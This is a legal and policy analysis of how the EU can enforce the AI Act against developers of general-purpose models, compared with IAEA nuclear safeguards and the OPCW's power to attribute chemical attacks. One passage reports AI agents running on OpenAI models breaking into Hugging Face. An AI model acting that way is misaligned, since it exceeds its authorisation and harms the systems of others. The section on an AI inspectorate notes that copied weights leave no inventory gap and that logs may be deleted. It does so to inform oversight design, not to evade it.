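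### An emergency power the Act does not mention

The implementing regulation goes further and lets the Commission keep a model off the EU market before opening proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines but do not mention interim measures. A developer could argue that a temporary ban is a new power rather than a detailed arrangement.

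The Commission has a precedent for an implied power to order interim measures. In *Camera Care* (1980), a British camera shop wanted emergency help against a manufacturer that had stopped supplying it. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the governing regulation did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (Springlex, 2024) contains another argument for the Commission. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in an older product-safety law, which allows authorities to postpone a hearing when a measure is urgent.

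However, EU legislators wrote express interim powers into two other digital laws in 2022, so leaving them out of the AI Act two years later looks deliberate. The rule on urgent hearings also depends on the authority already having the power to act. The Commission would be safest confining an emergency order to restrictions that Article 93 already allows it to request. If it went further, a court might well find that it had exceeded its powers.

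### The first requests for information

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month to make its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates these requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is likely to know, because his firm represents developers before the Office.

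One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined informal talks with the Office.

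The August requests were probably binding, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law a company may lawfully ignore a simple request, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for some AI systems under the Office's supervision. But Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 makes failure to comply punishable.

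No account published by early December reports an evaluation under Article 92, a market restriction or a fine. The Office did set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

Some Europeans wanted the Office to move faster. In July, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the platform Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Developers in the stricter tier must report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Act defines these incidents by their results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in at an American company might not have qualified.

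### If a developer refuses access

Suppose a Texan developer has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, of which €300 million comes from European customers. It sells access to a model online and has a representative in Dublin. The scientific panel warns that the model may help users attack power grids. The Commission asks for the developer's test results, finds them insufficient and orders the developer to give Commission testers access to the weights within a set time. The developer refuses because it fears a leak.

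The Commission could fine the developer up to €60 million merely for refusing access, without proving that the model is dangerous. The developer could challenge the access order in court, since all Commission decisions under the Act are open to review, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the judges suspended it.

If the developer lost and didn't pay, the Commission could enforce the fine through courts in the member states. Those courts could seize the developer's European bank accounts or money that European customers owed it. If the developer had no assets in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect, because American courts have traditionally refused to enforce foreign fines.

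The Commission could not send inspectors to Texas. Even inside the Union, Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not provide for the surprise inspections that the Commission can carry out in competition cases. The powers in these articles depend on the developer's cooperation. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set an amount, but it does not clearly authorise the Commission to impose a daily penalty until the developer complies.

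A developer this rich might pay €60 million to keep its weights secret. Losing €300 million in annual sales would hurt it much more, so market access is the Commission's main source of influence over foreign companies. The Commission would have to show that a restriction was proportionate, which would be easier if the developer's refusal had prevented any check of a serious danger than if the dispute were over a late document.

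A restriction would also work better on a model that runs only on the developer's servers than on one whose weights the developer has published. The developer can block European customers from its servers, although some would get around the block. A recall of published weights would not remove the copies already on European computers.

### Leaving the market

The developer might prefer to withdraw from the Union. It would no longer have to meet the Act's conditions for future sales, and the Office would have no authority over its next model if the company never offered that model in Europe. But it would still be liable for earlier breaches. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

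Fines can be hard to collect from developers outside the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Clearview had no office in the EU, disputed that European law applied to it and did not pay. A developer with European staff, data centres or large corporate customers would find it harder to ignore a fine than Clearview did. A developer that planned to return to the European market would have to settle the old case first.

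### A model used only inside a company abroad

Models that developers keep for their own use are the hardest for the Office to reach. A company in Seattle might train a very capable model and use it only to write software and run experiments. Nobody in Europe can buy the model, so in the ordinary sense it is not on the European market.

The Act's preamble goes some way towards covering such models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and then sells that system or puts it into service. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. The preamble therefore covers more internal uses of the most capable models than of other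 models.

Under the binding articles, a company that uses its own model only in Seattle fairly clearly falls outside the Act, because "putting into service" covers a company's own use only if that use is in the Union. The preamble helps to interpret the articles but cannot override them. The outcome is uncertain if engineers in Dublin use the model every day. The Commission could argue that the company had put the model into service there. The company would answer that its engineers were doing research, and Article 2 excludes research and development before a model reaches the market.

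Another part of Article 2 covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union. If the Seattle model were part of a system that screened job applicants for a Belgian employer, the rules for such systems could apply. The Commission still could not demand the weights under Article 92, because that power covers only general-purpose models that fall under the Act.

The Office has more power to examine how a model on the EU market was developed than to examine a model used only internally. Once a systemic-risk model is on the EU market, its developer must assess risks from the model's development as well as its use, and the Office can ask about internal testing and safeguards. The Office might learn from the answers that a stronger model exists in Seattle, but this would not give it the right to test that model.

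### How far the EU can delegate the power

EU law also limits which European body may exercise such powers. The leading case, *Meroni* (1958), arose in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had let two bodies governed by Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill.

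The Court of Justice found for Meroni. The High Authority could not delegate wider powers than it had, or free others from duties such as giving reasons for their decisions. It could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that a court could check against objective criteria, but not broad discretion to make policy, because the treaty had divided responsibility among particular institutions and companies relied on that division for protection.

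The Court applied this more generously in the short-selling judgment, C-270/12 (2014). Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. After the financial crisis, EU legislators allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, a separate EU agency, to ban the practice in an emergency. Britain, then a member state, argued that the agency had too much discretion and that Article 114 could not support decisions aimed at particular companies.

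Britain lost on both points. The agency could act only if national authorities had not adequately addressed a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability. It had to consult other bodies, and its bans lapsed unless it renewed them. The Court held that these conditions made the agency's discretion narrow enough to review. It also accepted that legislators could use Article 114 to let an agency take binding decisions where a common market needed rapid, expert action.

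*Meroni* limits the delegation of powers to outside bodies, so it hardly restricts the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, references to the Office now mean the Commission. The legislators therefore gave the power to an EU treaty institution, whose commissioners answer to Parliament. The Commission's internal rules still determine which decisions officials may take and which the commissioners must take together.

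*Meroni*, the older case, matters more for the outside experts who run evaluations. They can measure a model's abilities and report their findings, but the Commission must decide for itself whether the risk justifies a restriction. *Meroni* would also matter if the EU turned the Office into an independent agency. By the 2014 reasoning, legislators could let that agency withdraw models under listed conditions, subject to court review, but a power to ban any model it considered contrary to Europe's interests would be much harder to defend.

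### Whether an EU measure can apply worldwide

The Commission may order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but a European official worried about a global cyberattack might want it withdrawn everywhere. The closest precedent is *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, 2019), which concerned the right of people in the EU to have some links about them removed from search results. The French data protection authority (CNIL) told Google to remove such links from its sites worldwide. Google removed them only from its European sites and offered to block them for users who appeared to be in Europe, and CNIL fined it €100,000.

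The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require Google to remove links worldwide. It accepted that the EU could adopt such a requirement, because a link that people can open abroad may still harm someone in Europe. But many countries have no right to removal or balance it differently against the public's interest in information, and the legislation did not show that Parliament and the Council had chosen to extend the right beyond the Union. Google had to remove links from its versions for all the member states and, where necessary, prevent or seriously discourage European users from reaching them through its other versions. The Court added that EU law did not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal in a suitable case.

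On the same reading, the AI Act does not authorise the Commission to order a worldwide withdrawal. Its provisions on supply refer to the Union market, and Article 93 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". The Commission could require a developer to block Europeans from a model, including on foreign versions of the developer's website, but it would need much clearer wording in the Act to stop the developer from serving customers in Brazil.

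A developer that retrains a model to make it safer for Europe may find it cheaper to use the same version everywhere. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Christoph that a developer can sell one model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra paperwork. Limiting compliance to Europe was harder under the EU's data protection law, because companies had to rebuild their databases to comply. Iradukunda answers that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be costly.

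Christoph's argument is persuasive for documentation and copyright policies. For safety training, Iradukunda's seems stronger, although a developer can add a filter for European users without changing the weights. In either case, the developer decides whether to extend the change outside the EU. People in Brazil might get a model that refuses more of their requests because of a European rule they had no vote on. Their government could ask the developer for a different version but could not appeal against the EU's measure.

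### American and company objections

The US government objects to European regulation of American technology companies in general. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against tightening their rules on these companies. In July 2026 the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law from the AI Act. President Trump accused the Union of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

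When Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules in August 2025, the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The AI Act applies to the French developer Mistral as it does to OpenAI. The Commission's reply is a good answer to the claim that the EU lacks authority, since the United States also sets conditions for foreign products. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the burden falls mainly on Americans, who build many of the models in the stricter tier but have no vote in the EU.

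Among developers, Meta has made the most pointed legal objection. In July 2025 it refused to sign the code of practice because, in its view, the code went far beyond the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission replies that the code is voluntary and that developers may show compliance in other ways. But they must then persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. If officials rejected every method that differed from the code, the code would in effect become law without a vote in Parliament, and Meta's objection would be much stronger.

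The Commission promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers as enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. The requests of August 2026 do not show whether he is right, because answering a letter is a much smaller concession than opening a model's weights. If the Commission did fine an American developer, the United States might respond with tariffs on European cars or wine. The Court of Justice could not lift those tariffs even if it upheld the fine, and the exporters who paid them would press their own governments to restrain the Commission.

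## Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

The European Commission can demand the weights of a model it knows about, but it cannot easily search for a model that a developer has not disclosed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem with nuclear material until the 1990s. Its inspectors measured what governments declared and seldom looked for undeclared material. After two failures, the agency determined what searches its existing agreements allowed and asked its members to consent to those the agreements did not cover.

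A Board of Governors from 35 member states makes many of the agency's main decisions. The inspectors work for a secretariat led by a Director General, and their checks on nuclear material are called safeguards.

### What the standard agreement allows

At first the agency checked only particular items. A country that imported a reactor, for example, let inspectors confirm that it used the reactor and its fuel peacefully. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces the 1965 rules for this system. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, whether imported or produced domestically.

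The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements follow a 1972 template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Its second paragraph gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities in a state's territory or under its control. This duty includes material that the state has not declared.

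The paragraphs on method are narrower and rely mainly on bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{increases} - \text{decreases} - \text{closing stock}$$

A fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 519, the missing kilogram may be a measurement error, a loss in the pipes or a theft, so the agency must report how accurate its figures are. The method works for material in the accounts, but it cannot reveal a secret plant whose uranium was never recorded.

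Access is also limited. While inspectors are checking a state's first inventory, they may go wherever that inventory or their own inspections indicate nuclear material. Once routine inspections begin, they may visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities and examine the records. They usually give between a day and a week's notice, although the agreement allows some unannounced visits.

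Under paragraph 73, the agency can go further and make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state, including its explanations, is not adequate for the agency to do its job. But under paragraph 77 it must first consult the state, and it gets access to additional places "in agreement with the State". A state that objects can take the question to the Board and then to arbitration.

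The Board can cut this process short by deciding that access is "essential and urgent". The state then has a clear legal duty to admit the inspectors without waiting for the arbitrators. If it still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors have no means of forcing their way in.

### What Iraq's hidden programme showed

Iraq had signed an agreement of this type, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

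Critics asked why the agency had never made spot checks. An essay in an IAEA volume answers that its inspectors "are not international police" and had no power to search without authority. It adds that Iraq would have resisted and that other members would have seen the demand as political. This is only a partial defence, because the power to request a special inspection had been in the safeguards text for almost twenty years. The IAEA secretariat's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) attributed the weakness to "practical, rather than legal, considerations". Inspectors had little information about where to look.

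Inspectors had wide access in Iraq after the Gulf War because of a Security Council resolution, not the safeguards agreement. In April 1991 the Council used its binding powers to adopt Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire and required Iraq to declare its nuclear-weapons material, hand it over and accept inspections, including at sites it had not declared. Iraq had just lost the war and accepted these terms under heavy pressure. Even so, Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days that September after the team had seized documents.

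Resolution 687 applied only to Iraq, so the agency had to rely on its ordinary agreements when inspectors wanted to enter an undeclared building in any other country.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

Between 1991 and 1993, according to an IAEA report (2013), the Board asked the Director General to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This required no amendment because the standard agreement already covered all material. North Korea soon tested the Board's reading in practice.

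North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), in May 1992 North Korea submitted its first inventory and showed inspectors some plutonium, which it said it had separated from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste that supposedly came from the same process. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so a laboratory can compare the metal with its declared history. By July, the results showed that the plutonium did not match the fuel history North Korea had declared, and that the plutonium and waste did not seem to come from the same operation. North Korea might therefore have more plutonium than it had declared, but the agency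 could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

Waste from earlier operations might settle the question. In September, North Korea let agency officials briefly visit a building under military control, where they saw one storey. Later information indicated that the building had a basement. The agency asked to return and take samples, and then asked to see a second site that also appeared to hold nuclear waste.

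North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear activities, and that the agency had used information from a third party. The United States had supplied satellite photographs. Hans Blix, the Director General, answered that a military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think it relevant. As for the third-party information, agency officials explained that their own samples had raised the doubt, so they could not ignore other evidence about it.

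On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access to both sites under the article on special inspections. The Board decided on 25 February that access was essential and urgent, and asked for another report within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. Withdrawal takes effect after three months, and Blix replied that the safeguards agreement remained in force until then.

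On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had not complied with its agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the Board did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb, which would have been very hard without inspecting the sites. The Board referred the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and informed all the agency's members.

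In May, the Council called on North Korea to comply, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, but it imposed no sanctions. The campaign group WISE reported that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In March 1994, North Korea again stopped inspectors from finishing their work at its plutonium plant, according to the IAEA. The agency never carried out the special inspection, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

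The agency's legal position was strong throughout, because it had an express power that covered undeclared sites and the Board followed the procedure in the agreement. But the Security Council was unwilling to impose inspections on North Korea as it had on Iraq.

### Two lists of measures

In December 1993 the secretariat began a review of safeguards, meant to give inspectors more information and access to more places. It expected the work to take two years, so it called the review Programme 93+2. For each proposal, it had to decide whether the existing agreements gave it enough authority.

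The secretariat described two ways of reading those agreements in its 1995 report. Under one, the agency's duty to verify completeness implied whatever powers the duty required. Under the other, each measure needed explicit authority, even if the agency could not fulfil its duty without that measure. The disagreement resembles the one over implied powers in 1949. The secretariat took neither view in full. It examined the text, the drafting history and later practice for an explicit or implicit basis for each measure, and proposed to ask for new consent where it found none.

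| Subject | Within existing authority | Needing new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Old production records, a description of the fuel cycle, designs of planned facilities | Research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, makers of nuclear equipment |
| Environmental samples | Wherever inspectors already have access | At places that only new consent would open |
| Access beyond strategic points on nuclear sites | During early inspections and design checks | During routine inspections |
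| Unannounced inspections | At strategic points | Elsewhere on nuclear sites |
| Inspectors' travel | Visas that make unannounced visits possible | A simpler procedure for approving inspectors |

Environmental sampling shows how an old text can cover a new technique. Inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil and water, and a laboratory checks the samples for traces of nuclear material. Few people had this in mind in 1972, but the standard agreement lets inspectors use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible. The secretariat concluded that inspectors could take samples anywhere they already had a right to be, but the clause gave them no right to enter any other building.

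The agreement doesn't require states to grant multiple-entry visas, but it does allow unannounced inspections, which are difficult to carry out if inspectors must apply for a visa before each trip. The secretariat therefore treated granting suitable visas as an implied duty. However, it did not claim a general right to be told about research that involved no nuclear material. Such research might be the first sign of a weapons programme, but the agreements were about nuclear material.

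Blix told the Board in June 1995 that his own staff disagreed about how far the existing authority went. Greece thought the list of measures needing new consent could be much shorter. Brazil had warned in March that new obligations "could not be the result of unilateral interpretations". The Board endorsed the programme's general direction that month but took no decision on the secretariat's legal views.

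In June the Board took note of Blix's plan to begin with the first list and urged states to cooperate, on the understanding that the secretariat would consult each of them. This was weaker than a formal ruling that the measures were lawful. But governments had seen the proposed interpretation in writing and had time to object, so their later cooperation was better evidence of agreement than silence would have been.

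Trials in volunteer countries also helped by giving the Board some figures to discuss. Sweden and Finland estimated that the new approach would reduce their own inspection work by about 20 per cent. Canada spent two person-months preparing the extra information. The Australian governor observed that the countries most worried about side effects had not hosted trials, though they may have declined because they were already worried.

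Because the measures were split into two lists, the secretariat could start work on the first without waiting for a treaty text. A committee open to all members drafted the text for the second, as the IAEA's Director General reported in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Increasing the Efficiency of Safeguards*. The Board approved that text, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

A state that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including research and mining. Inspectors can then visit places outside the routine list, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The state may shield commercial secrets. If it cannot give access to a location outside its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions another way.

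The protocol binds only states that accept it. At the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. India and the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have their own protocols, bringing the total to 143. Another 47 states, including Brazil, had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. The agency must still try to verify that these states' declarations are complete, but it has fewer means of doing so.

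Consent can also be temporary. Iran began to apply the protocol provisionally in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with other powers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Iran stopped in February 2021, at the direction of its parliament, after almost three years of renewed American sanctions.

### The dispute over tailored inspections

For decades the secretariat planned inspections by type of facility, so that similar reactors in two countries received similar attention. It later began to plan for each country as a whole, an approach called the state-level concept. Analysts consider how a country could obtain material for a weapon, then concentrate inspections on the most plausible routes. In 2010 the safeguards department announced that it would extend the approach to all states, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the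 Law of Unintended Consequences*.

Russia began to challenge the concept in 2012. This surprised many people, because Russia is a nuclear-weapon state and the change would hardly affect inspections on its own territory. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that other governments asked whether the agency could vet so much data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it would later use elsewhere.

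Berdennikov (2014) sets out the Russian case most fully in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. He argued that inspections based on the type of facility leave little room for politics, whereas plans for individual countries depend on judgement and on information from outsiders. He said a hostile government could supply false allegations, or use inspectors to check what its spies had told it. He wanted the secretariat to disclose where such information came from and defend it openly before the Board. He also objected to some of the factors that would shape each plan, including the agency's past experience in the country, which he thought was a matter of the secretariat's opinion.

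In August 2014 the secretariat replied with a document of more than 60 pages (IAEA, 2014). It said the concept would bring no "additional rights or obligations" and would not change how the agency interpreted existing ones. It promised uniform procedures for states with the same type of agreement, and said that accounting for nuclear material would remain at the core of its work. Berdennikov welcomed these assurances and a resolution that the agency's members adopted that September, which required a state's agreement on practical arrangements for any measures not already in place. But he still wanted the rule on disclosure.

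The secretariat was probably right about its formal powers. The 1972 text sets maximum amounts of routine inspection. Below those limits, the agency must consider the state's fuel cycle and the quality of its accounting. It can therefore inspect one country more often than another and still be acting within the agreement.

Russia's point about evidence is harder to dismiss. False information does reach the agency, which found in 2003 that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. But the episode also shows that a competent secretariat can detect a forgery when it receives the documents. If the agency had to reveal every source, many governments would stop sharing what they knew. A better rule would be to tell the accused state the substance of the allegation before the Board acts on it, while protecting the source. The argument continues, and Gevorgyan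 (2026) was still questioning a former agency official about the approach in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*.

### States outside full safeguards

The most thorough nuclear inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons. Of the nine countries that have them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they choose the civilian facilities that inspectors may visit. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and their agreements cover only particular items. North Korea has admitted no inspectors since 2009.

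During the March 1995 debate, the Philippine governor raised this inequality and asked the secretariat to study which of the new measures could apply to states with limited agreements. He said most countries under full safeguards felt unfairly bound by comparison. India and Pakistan opposed the request, and the Board left it out of the chairman's summary. Blix replied that undeclared material mattered far more in a state that had promised to declare everything. His reply described the law fairly but did not address the Philippines' objection to the law itself.

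### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

An AI testing body could easily use the same two lists. A new test on a model that the body may already examine belongs on the first list, much as environmental sampling did. Entry to a data centre, or access to a model that a developer uses only internally, would normally belong on the second. The body's founders could make later changes easier by allowing any sound testing method while specifying which places and systems testers may access.

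Drafters of an AI treaty should decide at the start whether the evaluation body's duty covers all models of a certain kind or only those that developers declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency was able to begin looking for undeclared nuclear material without amending its safeguards agreements because the basic duty in them already covered it. If an AI treaty mentioned only declared models, testers would need a new agreement before they could look for others.

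New categories are harder to add. The agency's statute lets the Board add materials to the list under safeguards, but under the standard agreements an addition binds only the states that accept it. By 1999 it was clear that neptunium, which was not on the list, could fuel a nuclear explosive, but the Board chose voluntary monitoring instead of adding it. Governments would probably insist on a similar right to refuse if an AI evaluation body tried to cover new types of system.

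Samples gave the agency its own reason to question North Korea, and AI inspectors might find comparable discrepancies. If a developer reported one training run but its data centre had used enough electricity for three, inspectors could ask for the computer logs. This evidence would be weaker than nuclear samples, because the extra power might have gone to serving customers, and electricity records cannot show which program was running.

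Material accounting does not work for model weights. Removing eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount the agency associates with one bomb, leaves a shortfall in the inventory, but copying a model leaves the original in place and the inventory still balances. Copying also leaves no dust for inspectors to sample. It may leave a log entry, but the operator may be able to delete it. Testers can sometimes tell that one model derives from another, but they must first obtain both.

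By early 1994 the agency had shipped Iraq's known weapons-usable uranium out of the country, so Iraq could no longer use it. Removing a model's weights may not have the same effect, because a government that surrenders one copy may have kept another.

Training a very large model requires thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their use with what developers report. But a finished model can run on far less hardware than it took to train. An AI inspectorate might therefore be fairly confident that nobody had trained a new frontier model in the data centres it watched, but still be unable to confirm that a country held no copy of an existing one.

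## How chemical weapons inspectors gained the power to assign blame

In June 2018, a majority of members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The vote extended the organization's work without a new protocol like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up when it wanted access that its agreements did not give it. Russia and others called the decision unlawful, and no court has settled the matter.

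The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the production, possession and use of these weapons. All 193 parties sit in its principal organ, the Conference. A smaller Executive Council handles compliance between sessions, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General employs the inspectors.

### Inspectors who could not name the attacker

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of military intervention after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Reports of chemical attacks continued, and in April 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, or probably had, but its mandate did not include identifying the attacker.

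The UN Security Council filled this gap in August 2015 with Resolution 2235, which created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible. According to *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, which OPCW members adopted in 2018, the mechanism held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also found that the Islamic State group had used chemical weapons in Syria.

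Because the mechanism depended on the Security Council, one permanent member could end it. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism issued its report on Khan Shaykhun, and the mandate expired in November. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, Russian vetoes also blocked later attempts to restart investigations, and the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the lack of attribution a "major gap".

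### The special session of June 2018

According to SWP (2018), Britain cited the Russian veto when it asked for a special session of the Conference on 29 May 2018. Britain also had its own grievance, a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury that March. Thirty countries supported the British draft. SIPRI reports that members rejected all five proposed amendments and then adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions.

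Under Article VIII(18) of the Convention, the Conference should try to reach consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so the decision needed 71 of the 106 votes cast, and it received 82. The rule does not require a majority of all members, so the decision passed even though, as Russia pointed out, 111 of the 193 members had not supported it.

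The decision required the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. It covered only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely, and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. For attacks elsewhere, the Director-General could help identify those responsible only if the state where the attack took place asked, so Syria was the only country where the OPCW would assign blame without an invitation. To investigate the Syrian attacks, the Secretariat created an Investigation and Identification Team, which The Moscow Times (2018) reported would have ten specialists.

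### The legal arguments

The decision's sponsors relied on four provisions. Article VIII(19) lets the Conference decide any matter related to the Convention that a party raises. Article VIII(20) requires the Conference to oversee implementation, promote the Convention's object and purpose, and review compliance. Under Article VIII(37), the Secretariat carries out functions that the Conference delegates to it. For investigations of alleged use, Part XI, paragraph 26 of the Convention's Verification Annex requires inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapons.

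Russia answered that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to attribute violations, and that members could create one only by amending the Convention under Article XV. An amendment fails if a single party votes against it. Russia also argued that attribution was part of the power to coerce states, which belonged to the Security Council. *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) adds that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of the joint mechanism, a body it had neither set up nor controlled.

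India voted against the decision because, it argued, the Director-General would receive "unprecedented and unchecked powers" that could be used for partisan ends (Clingendael Spectator, *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons*).

In *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, Orakhelashvili (2020) makes the fullest academic case against the decision. He accepts that the organization's general purposes might be wide enough to include attribution, but he objects mainly that the Conference gave the task to the wrong organ. The Convention confines the Secretariat to verification and technical support, and Article VIII(40) requires it to refer unresolved doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. The Conference can create subsidiary organs for its own functions, but in his view it cannot expand the Secretariat's functions.

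### How well each reading fits the text

Paragraph 26 of the annex requires inspectors to report clues to a weapon's origin, such as an additive in a sarin sample that is known from Syria's stockpile. It does not require them to conclude who used the weapon, and origin alone cannot prove that, since someone could have stolen it. The sponsors needed more, so the 2018 decision ordered the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on" information about origin, which the annex already required inspectors to report.

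Article VIII(20) is a better legal basis for the power to assign blame. Every party has promised never to use chemical weapons, and the Conference must review the parties' compliance. It cannot decide whether Syria broke this promise without finding out whether Syria used chemical weapons. The power to investigate this follows from the express power to review compliance, so it could pass even the narrower test for implied powers that Judge Hackworth proposed in 1949.

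Orakhelashvili replies that verification concerns the possession of weapons, whereas attribution concerns conduct in a war. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the verification annex, which devotes a whole part to alleged use. He also says the OPCW set up no attribution mechanism during earlier atrocities, but his example is Iraq in the early 1990s, and the OPCW did not exist until 1997.

His point about the Secretariat is stronger, because the Convention leaves judgements on compliance to governments. Whether the decision respected that division depends on what the team does. In its first report, OPCW (2020), the team said that it could establish facts but could not make final findings of non-compliance or decide anyone's criminal guilt. Within those limits, its work fits Article VIII(37), since the Conference had delegated fact-finding and the reports go to the Council. In practice,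 though, once the team has reported that a Syrian military aircraft dropped sarin, the Council has little left to decide about whether Syria broke the ban.

The argument about the Security Council is the weakest. The UN Charter gives the Council primary, not exclusive, responsibility for peace, and naming an attacker does not coerce anyone. Even Orakhelashvili accepts that a mechanism to establish liability does not inherently belong to the Council alone. Articles VIII(36) and XII(4) also provide for the OPCW to bring grave cases to the UN, which would be difficult if it could not say who was responsible. States did go to the Security Council in 2015 to have those responsible identified, which Russia could cite, but they had another reason to go there, because only the Council could order Syria to open every site the investigators considered relevant.

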